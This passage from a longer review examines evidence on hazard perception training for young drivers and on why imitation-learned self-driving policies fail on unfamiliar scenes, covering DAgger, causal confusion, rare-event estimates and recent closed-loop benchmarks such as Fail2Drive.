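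Horswill and colleagues designed a course to slow this forgetting. It has six half-hour online sessions, at least a week apart, because people remember more when they spread their practice out. The sessions include more than 100 clips of real crashes. Some exercises work like the prediction tests, but the trainee then hears an expert's predictions and sees what happened. In others, the trainee gives a running commentary on a drive and compares it with an expert's. Between sessions, trainees practise on the road, for instance by asking themselves what they would hit if they crashed within the next five seconds.

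The researchers randomly assigned drivers under 25 to the course or to a waiting list, and 108 provided results. The trained group predicted more hazards than the waiting-list group about nine days after the course and again after about ten weeks, with no significant decline between the two tests. The course did not make drivers more confident in their own skill, which matters because earlier driver training sometimes increased crashes, possibly by encouraging people to take more risks.

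The test closely resembled the prediction exercises in the course, so it was closer to the training than the Greenfield drives were. *Online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking speeding and over revving* reports a randomised trial of everyday driving, which provides better evidence that the course changes behaviour. The fall in speeding is the most important result, since driving more slowly would help with any hazard that appears late.

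The least encouraging of the simulator studies is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Simulator-Based Evaluation of Two Hazard Anticipation Training Programs for Novice Drivers* (2020). It followed 109 newly licensed 15- and 16-year-olds in Iowa. Each drove a simulator for about 22 minutes, passing 15 places where a hazard could emerge. Researchers had randomly assigned them to one of two computer courses or to no training, and tested them again about six weeks later. Trained teenagers often improved, but so did untrained ones, and few differences between the trained and untrained groups were statistically significant.

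ACCEL, one of the two courses, had earlier beaten a placebo in five of the six skills it taught, according to NHTSA. The benefit may have faded within six weeks, or the Iowa study may have been too small to detect it, since drivers varied widely and the groups differed by chance before training. The AAA Foundation warns against reading the Iowa result as evidence that the courses do not work. The gain in Greenfield therefore looks better than what a typical course achieves.

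### The California crash trial

Thomas and colleagues ran the first large test of whether RAPT prevents crashes, with funding from the US government. Between April and September 2011, staff at six California licensing offices approached drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test. About 78% agreed to take part for $30, giving a sample of 5,251. Each office ran RAPT one week and the next week ran a comparison program that contained only RAPT's opening test, with no feedback. The researchers used state records to count each driver's crashes and traffic violations over the following year.

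This course was shorter than the one in Greenfield. Trainees repeated each scene at most once, then the program marked the hazard with a red oval and explained it. Although the training part took only eight minutes on average, trainees went from spotting 2.0 of the nine hazards to 6.8. The comparison group did not repeat the test, so part of that gain may reflect practice. The final test also used the same photographs as the training.

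Overall, the trained group had 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers and the comparison group had 8.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trained men had about 23.7% fewer crashes than men in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Trained women had about 10.7% more crashes than women in the comparison group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

| Crashes per 100 drivers in the first year | Comparison | RAPT |
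|---|---|---|
| Men, licensed at 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Men, licensed at 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Men, licensed at 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Women, licensed at 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Women, licensed at 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Women, licensed at 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Training had no clear effect on how many weeks passed before a driver's first crash. It also had no effect on traffic violations, but this is less informative because RAPT does not teach traffic law.

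### How far to trust a benefit in one sex

The result for men is some evidence that the training had an effect. Thomas and colleagues had planned to compare the sexes, and if the training did nothing, a difference at least as large as the one among men would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But testing two groups separately gives two chances of a false positive, and with the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. A stricter threshold of 2.5% allows for the two tests, and the result for men would still pass it.

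The evidence that training affects men and women differently is weaker. Thomas and colleagues fitted five statistical models and focused on one in which this difference was just significant (p = 0.047), but it was not significant in the fullest model (p = 0.058). Earlier research had given no reason to expect a difference. The trial also assigned whole weeks at each office to groups, rather than individual drivers, which makes chance differences between the groups a little more likely than a standard test assumes.

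The size of the benefit is also hard to believe. McKnight and McKnight found that failures to search contributed to 43% of young drivers' crashes. If RAPT works only by improving search, it would have to prevent more than half of those crashes to reduce the total by 23.7%, and an eight-minute lesson is unlikely to do that. Curry's study attributed only 21% of crashes caused by teenagers' errors to poor scanning, so even preventing all of those would not be enough. The 95% confidence interval for men runs from about 5% to 42% fewer crashes, and the true effect, if there is one, is probably nearer the lower end.

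The researchers suggest that men may have benefited more because they drive more and speed more, so better scanning has more chances to help them. They also cite evidence that men gain more from computer-based training, but this fits poorly with their own data, in which men and women improved by almost the same amount on the hazard test. Drivers who improved more on the test also did not crash less. Alternatively, the men in the comparison group may have crashed unusually often by chance. Their crash rate was well above the rates of the trained men and both groups of women, which were all similar. But young men often crash more than young women, so the same pattern could mean that training removed the men's excess risk.

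*How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, calls the California study a randomised controlled trial and states that hazard training permanently improves observation. But Thomas and colleagues describe their assignment method as "quasi-random", and the Greenfield follow-up lasted about eight months on average. The California result justifies another large trial, but a licensing authority should not count on 23.7% fewer crashes among young men, or conclude from this one study that women do not benefit.

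### British and Dutch results

Britain has since run a randomised trial called Driver2020, which the Department for Transport made public in its *Driver 2020 evaluation* (2025). The trial tested five kinds of voluntary help for learners and new drivers aged 17 to 24, including a hazard perception course with three online modules. Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) report in *Driver2020* that the 769 people in the hazard training group had collisions at about the same rate in their first year as the 925 in the control group, at 0.041 and 0.045 per 1,000 miles respectively.

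Only 3% to 16% of the people offered each of the five schemes took part, according to *Driver2020*, the project's summary report (Helman and Weekley, 2024). If hazard training cut crashes by 23.7% among those who took it, 16% participation would lower the rate for everyone offered it by only about 4%, which this trial could not have detected. The pandemic had also cut the number of learners in the study to less than half the target, and the collisions were self-reported. The trial is therefore much better evidence about the value of offering a voluntary course than about the value of completing one.

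Learners who completed at least one module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, which in Britain includes the hazard perception test, compared with 1.37 for similar people in the control group. Weekley and colleagues also state that these learners reported less speeding in their first three months, but their summary gives average speeding scores of 14.3 for the trained learners and 11.4 for the controls, where higher scores mean more speeding. Either the figures or the description must be wrong, so the speeding result can't be relied on.

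*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) reports on 2,372 people in the Netherlands who learned to drive partly on simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some had taken about four hours of hazard training, which included virtual crashes. This group needed about 39 hours of lessons on the road, compared with 43 for the others, and 64% passed the driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52%. The two groups differed little after they got their licences. About 10% of the trained drivers and 9% of the others reported an accident in their first year, and both groups reported almost the same number of violations.

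This study was not randomised. Hazard training was available only on newer simulators, so trained and untrained learners may have differed in other ways. The lead author works for the company that makes the simulators. Only 124 trained drivers answered the question about first-year accidents, and about 12 of them had had one, so even a substantial reduction could have gone unnoticed. The trained group had also spent about four fewer hours on real roads, which may have offset some of the benefit.

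Kuipers and colleagues interpret the result by separating hazard awareness from risk awareness. Hazard awareness is the conscious skill of spotting a particular danger, and people can learn it in lessons. Risk awareness is a largely unconscious habit of leaving a safety margin, and it depends more on emotion and motivation. A new driver may know that a van can hide a child and still pass it at full speed. They suggest teaching larger safety margins during supervised driving. Their data cannot show that this would work, but such training would address a weakness of courses that teach only where to look. Wider margins would also help with unfamiliar hazards, because a slower driver has more time to work out what lies ahead.

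### Licensing tests and graduated licensing

A compulsory hazard perception test avoids low participation, because everyone who wants a licence has to prepare for it. In interviews for the British trial, learners said they were more willing to use material that might help them pass their theory test. Helman and Weekley consider hazard tests a useful part of licensing, because new drivers have to show a minimum level of skill before they drive alone. However, learners may practise for the scoring system rather than for real driving.

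Graduated licensing instead limits night driving and passengers so that novices gain experience in safer conditions first. Its minimum learning periods also mean that people are older when they start driving alone. Helman and Weekley report that these systems have reduced risk in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whereas education and training have been less successful. The British government commissioned Driver2020 partly in the hope of finding alternatives that would not restrict young people's freedom, but none of the five it tested reduced collisions.

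Graduated licensing has the main advantage of not depending on teenagers remembering a lesson. A 17-year-old who doesn't drive late at night avoids the risk of crashing then, however poor their scanning is. But the restrictions provide no practice in the conditions they rule out, which is one possible reason for the extra crashes in New Jersey in the month when drivers moved to a full licence. Supervised practice at night and in bad weather could prepare novices for some of the conditions they will face when the restrictions end.

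## Why a policy learned from data can fail outside it

When a teenager on a practice drive drifts towards the kerb, a parent points it out and the teenager steers back, so the practice includes both mistakes and recoveries. Behaviour cloning largely leaves these out, because the policy learns from recordings of experts who seldom drift. The policy may also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the experts' actions instead of what caused them. Some hazards are so rare that the recordings contain few or no examples.

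### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly further left than an expert would. The next camera image shows the car a little closer to the line than usual, in a position the training data hardly cover. The policy is less reliable there, so its next error is likely to be larger. The policy's own steering causes this distribution shift, which can happen on a familiar road in ordinary weather.

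Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell to put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the policy errs at any one step, measured in the situations that experts encounter. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a drive. Then

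J(cloned policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

The bound grows with T² because the policy has T chances to make its first error, and that error can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. With ε = 0.0001 errors per decision and T = 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the policy makes εT = 0.01 errors on average when tested on the experts' recordings. When the policy drives for itself, the upper bound is εT² = 1 expected error, a hundred times as many. In one worst-case example that Ross and colleagues cite, the same values give about half an error, which is within a factor of about two of the bound.

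Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the learner drive while the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The new examples join the old ones, the policy trains again on all of them, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes

J(DAgger policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a remainder.

Here ε′ is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.0001, the main term is 0.01 errors over 100 steps, and more rounds of training shrink the remainder.

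This improvement depends on several conditions. The expert must be available to label the learner's mistakes and able to recover from them quickly. If a car is sliding towards a wall, even an expert may be unable to save it, so u can approach T and the advantage disappears. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Some policy of the chosen type must also do well in all the situations the learner reaches. These may be harder than the experts' own, so ε′ may be larger than ε.

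Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps of human driving did not help the cloned policy stay on the track, because the laps were very similar and it learned little from them about recovering. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting free.

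Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic objective given in the first section can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a single policy for all time steps, and a type of policy that can represent the expert exactly. The last condition is hard to meet in driving. For example, a human may brake on hearing a siren, but a policy that has only cameras cannot reproduce that reaction.

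Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a less hopeful result for actions such as steering, where a copy is nearly always slightly off. In some systems the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system damps small disturbances. This holds for any method that learns only from expert recordings, so long as the resulting policy responds smoothly and predictably to the current situation. They found that a policy can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by drawing its actions from a learned range of possibilities, as diffusion models do. Plain cloning can also work if the expert data are varied enough to include small deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two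 of these remedies, chunking and more varied expert data. All these theorems concern worst cases and don't give the error rate of a real car.

On public roads, developers cannot let a weak policy drive into danger just to label the result. They can instead learn from the moments when a safety driver takes over. New Atlas, a technology news site, described an early test by the British company Wayve, whose car learned to follow a lane within 20 minutes by treating each human correction as a sign of a mistake. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly used takeovers to train a robot. They added a small correction module to its existing policy and updated the module as an operator stepped in. Two hours of human data raised the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

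A policy can also learn from its own mistakes in simulation. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) describes a "teacher" policy that learned this way, by reinforcement learning in interactive worlds built from real driving logs, without copying human paths. A camera-based policy then learned by copying the teacher, so errors could build up again at that stage. Using recorded drives also limits the kinds of hazard the simulated worlds contain.

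### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can predict an expert's actions well without learning the reasons for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that films both the windscreen and the dashboard. When the expert brakes for a pedestrian, a dashboard light comes on, so a policy can predict braking in the recordings almost perfectly from the light. When that policy drives, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only when the car brakes. If the developers cover the dashboard in the recordings, the same network learns to respond to the pedestrian.

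Even with the dashboard removed, the car's own speed can mislead a policy in much the same way. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an openly published driving policy, explains that most recorded driving is uneventful, so current speed predicts future speed very well. When the car ahead slows, a policy that relies on this correlation holds its speed and brakes too late.

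Such a mistake can add little to a policy's training error. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute and the recording has ten frames a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the two frames in which braking starts and stops. It is right on 598 of the 600 frames in each minute, or 99.7% of the time, yet it would never begin to brake on its own.

De Haan and colleagues report an experiment in which other researchers measured the effect in a realistic driving game. Two policies had the same design, but only one received a history of the car's recent positions. The policy with the history was better at predicting held-out expert driving, so an open-loop test would have favoured it. But when the two policies drove, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied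 widely between runs.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off. They then either had versions of it drive and checked which inputs went with good results, or asked an expert about the situations where the versions disagreed most. KE:SAI instead delays inputs that the policy could rely on too heavily. Its network first learns to interpret camera images, then learns to drive with its speed as an input, and receives points along the intended route only in the last stage. Even in that stage, three-quarters of the training examples have no route points, so the policy cannot rely on following them.

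Guo and colleagues had the same problem with their robot. Their correction module had to learn the difference between the operator's action and the robot's planned action. If the module received the planned action as an input, it could cancel that action exactly and would then have to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. They proved that more data would not remove this shortcut, and solved the problem by withholding the planned action from the module. But each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and they call causal confusion in general "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

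An expert driver slows near a parked van because someone may be behind it, but the recording contains only the van, the street and the car's falling speed. A policy trained on such recordings might learn to slow for large objects that block the view, when the road narrows, or when the car in front slows. All three rules could fit the recordings equally well, but on a wide street with no car in front, only the first would slow the car before a child stepped out from behind the van.

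### Events missing from the data

Better training cannot teach a policy about kinds of event that its data lack. Developers can, however, estimate how often such events will turn up, using a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a record contains N encounters, and N₁ kinds of encounter appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

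If we remove one encounter from the record, its kind will be missing from the rest only if the record contained that kind once. This is true of N₁ / N of the encounters, where N₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once and N is the total number of encounters. The chance that the next encounter on the road is of a new kind should be about the same.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters with hazards, and 300 kinds of hazard appear only once, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a horse on a roundabout. An estimated 300 / 10,000, or about 3%, of future encounters will then be with kinds of hazard missing from the record. If the fleet has 1,000 encounters a day, it should expect roughly 30 of these the next day.

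More driving reduces this share, but often slowly, because new kinds of encounter keep appearing. If the invented fleet collected ten times as much data, for a total of 100,000 encounters, and 1,500 kinds appeared only once, the estimate would fall only by half, to 1.5%.

The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a record from Phoenix in summer cannot give the rate of new hazards in Boston in January. The result also depends on how finely engineers sort the encounters. If they count every breed of dog separately, they will find many more kinds that appear only once. The estimate also does not measure danger. The new encounters may be mostly harmless but include a serious hazard, such as a flooded underpass.

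Even a hazard that appears in the data may have little effect on the policy. Behaviour cloning averages over all examples, so a hazard that appears in one of 10,000 examples contributes only a ten-thousandth of the training objective. Developers can give rare examples more weight or create variations in simulation, as Waymo does, but only for kinds of events they have thought of or already recorded.

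### Can a policy tell when a scene is unfamiliar?

A policy that recognised an unfamiliar scene could slow down or ask for help. In 2020, Filos and colleagues proposed a way to do this called robust imitative planning. They trained several models on random resamplings of the same expert data. The models learn to score plans similarly in familiar scenes, where many examples constrain them, but may differ widely elsewhere. For a planned path y and sensor data x, the measure of unfamiliarity is

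u(y) = variance across the models of log q(y | x; θₖ),

where θₖ stands for the parameters of model k. A large variance means the models disagree about whether an expert would drive that way.

To choose a path, the cautious version of the system rates each plan by the lowest score any model gives it, then picks the plan with the highest rating. Suppose three models score one plan −1, −1 and −12, and another plan −4, −4 and −5. With either of the first two models alone, the system would choose the first plan. The cautious version chooses the second because its lowest score is −5, while the first plan's is −12. A further version asks an expert to take over when the variance passes a set threshold, and learns from what the expert does.

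Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town lacked. With the cautious rule, the models completed 87.5% of drives on hills, while a comparable single model completed 70%. On roundabouts, the rates were 42% and 20%. Disagreement among the models was also a useful warning sign four seconds before a crash. The success rate rose further as the expert supplied more demonstrations, but the researchers warned that such a system may need many of them and can forget what it learned earlier.

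Commercial driving systems have since begun asking for help through remote assistance. In much of the robotics work that Guo and colleagues review, a human operator decides when to step in. They favour this arrangement because a policy cannot detect its systematic errors through its own perception.

Checking for disagreement between models can miss such errors for the same reason. All the models learn from the same recordings, so all of them may learn to hold their speed when the car ahead slows. They would then agree on the wrong plan, and the variance would be low.

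Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would not warn of a child hidden behind a parked van, because a parked van is a familiar scene. Once the child steps out, there is no time to consult an expert.

A system can also detect an unfamiliar situation and still respond unsafely. The models score how closely a plan resembles expert driving, which is only an indirect measure of safety. At a flooded road, they may disagree strongly and still give stopping a poor score, because the recorded experts seldom stopped on an open road. Developers can add a rule to stop whenever disagreement exceeds a threshold, but cars will stop needlessly in traffic if the threshold is too low and continue into hazards if it is too high.

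### The 20-hours argument

These weaknesses are part of the background to a well-known argument by Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who first made it while chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta). He points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while software needs vastly more data, and concludes that machine learning lacks something important.

Yann LeCun's figures for how much training humans and software need to learn to drive have changed over the years. The earliest version is probably in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews excerpted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*. There LeCun said that a human learns in 15 hours "without crashing into anything", while a car using reinforcement learning would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times. In *Learning From Observation*, an essay looking ahead to 2020, he raised the human figure to 20 hours and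 claimed only that people learn to drive "fairly safely" in that time. He put imitation learning at hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning at millions. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), which he wrote with Ishan Misra, changed the software figure to thousands of hours of human driving data. LeCun (2024) still used the 20-hour figure in lecture slides, applying it to "any 17 year-old".

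Neither the essay nor the 2021 article cites a study for the 20 hours, and the figure looks low. Most US states require 50 hours of supervised practice, and learners in the Dutch simulator study took about 40 hours of lessons on the road. New drivers are also most dangerous when they start driving alone, so LeCun's 20 hours end well before a teenager can drive safely. But replacing 20 hours with 50, or even several hundred, would still leave a large gap.

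The amount of data that software needs also depends on the task. Wayve's car drove short distances on unfamiliar British roads after 20 hours of experience, according to New Atlas. Boston University's *Cars that learn how to drive themselves by watching other cars* describes a simulated car that reached its destination safely 92% of the time after training on one hour of data. Neither could have replaced a human driver in a city, where an 8% failure rate would be far too high. KE:SAI trained its policy on about 1,800 hours of driving and outperformed Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours, in one simulator. About seven of KE:SAI's hours came from that simulator's own training scenes, which may have helped. The comparison suggests that better training methods can greatly reduce the data needed, at least on benchmarks.

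### What a teenager brings to the first lesson

LeCun attributes the gap to the background knowledge people already have of how the world works. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery and could send the car into a skid. When a hazard is unfamiliar, that knowledge may matter more than driving lessons.

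At 15 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has spent about 93,000 hours seeing, moving and watching other people move. That is more than the 80,000 hours used for Alpamayo 1, although few of the teenager's hours were in a car and almost none at the wheel. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, concludes that most comparisons of how much data people and networks need to learn are unfair. It describes driving lessons as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining, whereas a network that starts from random settings has to learn what objects are as well as how to drive.

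Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, accepted this point in the discussion below the essay but argued that nobody can yet take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and still teach it to drive in 30 hours. If that were possible, he wrote, it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer.

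Byrnes also doubts that the quantity of sensory experience explains human learning. Most of the brain's sensory input is visual, yet people born blind are generally as capable as anyone else. This is a good objection to counting hours of sight as training data, but it is weaker for driving, which requires sight.

Software no longer has to start from nothing either. Waymo has its Gemini-trained model, and Wang built *DriveZero*'s perception part from several existing vision models. General models can also control machines without special training. Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only written instructions, completed 99.6% of selected tasks with a simulated robot. That result weakens the claim that machines lack the general knowledge to learn new physical tasks quickly, but it does not yet answer Byrnes's argument. Robotaxi companies still rely on enormous amounts of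 driving data, although they need some of it to check safety as well as to train.

LeCun's preferred remedy is a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. Choromanska (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested his proposed type of world model on driving. Existing versions were either accurate but slow or fast but too poor for planning. A new version ran 100 times faster and, given an image of its destination, could plan how to get there without being trained to drive. At best, it finished an average of 2.8 metres from goals 20 metres away, which is most of the width of a lane. But adding what it had learned to an ordinary cloned policy raised that policy's benchmark score from 80.2 to 85.4.

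General knowledge also helps only if it affects how the driver or the software acts. Most teenagers know that wet roads are slippery, yet driving too fast for the conditions accounted for about a fifth of the crashes caused by teenagers' errors in Curry's study. A vision-language model may describe floodwater correctly even though the driving policy it advises was trained on few examples of stopping for floodwater. The teenager's advantage in an unfamiliar situation is therefore smaller than the snow example suggests, and a pretrained model's knowledge of hazards is only weak evidence of how the car will drive.

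## Tests of learned policies on unfamiliar scenes

Researchers test learned driving policies in scenes missing from their training data, because a model that can describe floodwater may still drive into it. Such tests are fairly new, and older benchmarks made the policies look better at handling unfamiliar hazards than they were.

### Why older benchmarks overstated generalisation

An open-loop test scores a policy's plans on recorded scenes, whereas in a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the policy's actions affect what happens next. Most academic closed-loop tests run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that the leading CARLA benchmarks reuse a small set of objects and test policies on the scenarios they trained on. A policy can then pass by memorising that a traffic cone means a lane change, without learning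 anything about obstacles in general.

The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. But most recorded driving is uneventful. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, report that straight driving and ordinary turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded city drives. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, cite studies in which programs scored well on nuScenes by extending the car's past motion, without using camera images.

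Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, showed that distance error depends little on hazards. They digitally removed a pedestrian from real frames and compared the plans of six released policies with and without them. The distance error changed by at most 7 centimetres, so it could not show whether a policy had responded to the pedestrian. More elaborate scores can also mislead. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the policy AutoVLA ranked first of the six across 783 scenes from Singapore, but fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path.

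### Fail2Drive's paired routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues published Fail2Drive in April 2026 to measure how much worse policies drive when a scene becomes unfamiliar. It has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, averaging 219 metres per route. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. One is a familiar CARLA route, and the other adds a hazard or distraction from one of 17 new scenario classes. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the familiar route, and a wild animal crosses it on the new one. Developers are not allowed to train policies on the new scenarios.

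All seven learned policies succeeded less often on the new routes, with an average relative drop of 22.8%. SimLingo, which combines a single camera with a language model, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the new ones, a relative drop of 30.6%.

The table shows the drops by type of shift for the four policies that did best on familiar routes. HiP-AD uses six cameras, TransFuser++ uses a camera and lidar, and PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The measure is the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions.

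| What the new route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar response, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something that looks unfamiliar | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
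| Ignoring something irrelevant, such as roadworks in another lane | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The 53.6% drop probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In several of those tests the familiar route is an empty road, so the new route is harder as well as unfamiliar. The two middle rows are fairer comparisons because both routes in a pair generally require the same manoeuvre. They suggest that these policies can brake for many things they have never encountered, but are much worse at steering round them.

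Some of the failures involved clearly visible objects. When large unfamiliar obstacles blocked the lane, the four policies' scores fell to between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one example, TransFuser++ did not detect an obstacle that was obvious in the lidar data. In another, it detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed, and crashed.

In the hardest test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four policies' scores fell from around 100 to zero. The photograph could look like open road in a camera image, but TransFuser++ also failed, even though its lidar measures distance. One wall in five showed plain bricks instead of a road, and no policy passed that version either.

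Other failures came from missing cues. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero, although it still received the exact position of everything in its way. This looks like the causal confusion described in the previous section.

SimLingo collided in 87% of the tests in which a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead. It slowed down, but its language output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded better to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

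A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the new routes, so nearly all were solvable. But the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well a rule-based driver handles scenarios its rules weren't written for.

Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary for robustness in the real world, though they do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. Calling it necessary seems too strong. Most of the tested policies learned to drive from CARLA's small set of objects, and a policy trained on millions of miles of varied real driving might never learn to rely on one type of warning sign.

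### When closed-loop scores reward the wrong action

Closed-loop scores can also favour bad driving. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, made policies drive between two parked cars and narrowed the gap until no car could fit. When the gap was too narrow, SimLingo never stopped and hit the parked cars in all 12 runs, but its average driving score was 52.2, compared with 40.6 for TransFuser++, which stopped every time. SimLingo scored higher because it completed more of the route by pushing through, which outweighed the collision penalty.

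The same researchers tested whether policies would wait for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left. In 29 runs, the gaps were too short to cross safely, whether the car was stopped or already moving. TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, waited in six of those runs, a policy called BridgeDrive waited in three, and the other learned policies never waited. TFv6 had stopped at every impassable gap between the parked cars, so a policy that handles one kind of blockage well may not handle others well.

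TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from demonstrations by the rule-based expert, which waited in only 13 of the 29 runs. When a vending machine stuck out into the lane, the expert and both policies hit it in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass. SimLingo also hit it every time.

### Removing the pedestrian from the picture

Yang and colleagues' study, from September 2026, used real images instead of a simulator. For each frame they made one version without the pedestrian and another that looked as if it had been taken at night. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in every original frame, in 8.5% of the frames after removal and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. The researchers then measured how far each edit moved a policy's plan for the next 2.5 seconds:

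F = average distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian

I = average distance between the original plan and the plan for the darkened frame

A large F shows that the pedestrian affected the plan, but the car may have moved towards the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a response as avoidance only if F and the increase in average clearance from the pedestrian were each at least half a metre. Where they had a plan for the darkened frame, F also had to exceed I.

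They applied this test to the 246 Singapore scenes. The car was stationary in most of them, so they also ran each scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. Six policies at three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of these, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went, so the policy needed to respond. The policy genuinely avoided the pedestrian in 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. Across the 787 cases, the median gain in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every policy.

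A separate measure, hazard sensitivity, shows how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible. It uses nuScenes frames in which the policy needed to respond:

hazard sensitivity = (ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh ΔS) / 4

Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian removed. A is 1 if the plan avoids a collision and 0 otherwise. C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range 0 to 1. T is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian. S is the average clearance in metres, and the tanh function keeps its contribution between −1 and 1.

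Suppose a policy plans a path that would hit a pedestrian, but when the pedestrian is visible, it plans one that passes half a metre away. If the average clearance also grows by half a metre and T stays the same, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.46) / 4, or about 0.49. The six policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the human driver's recorded path scored 0.57.

| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | Hazard sensitivity | Pedestrian's effect ÷ lighting's effect | Planned collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed |
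|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

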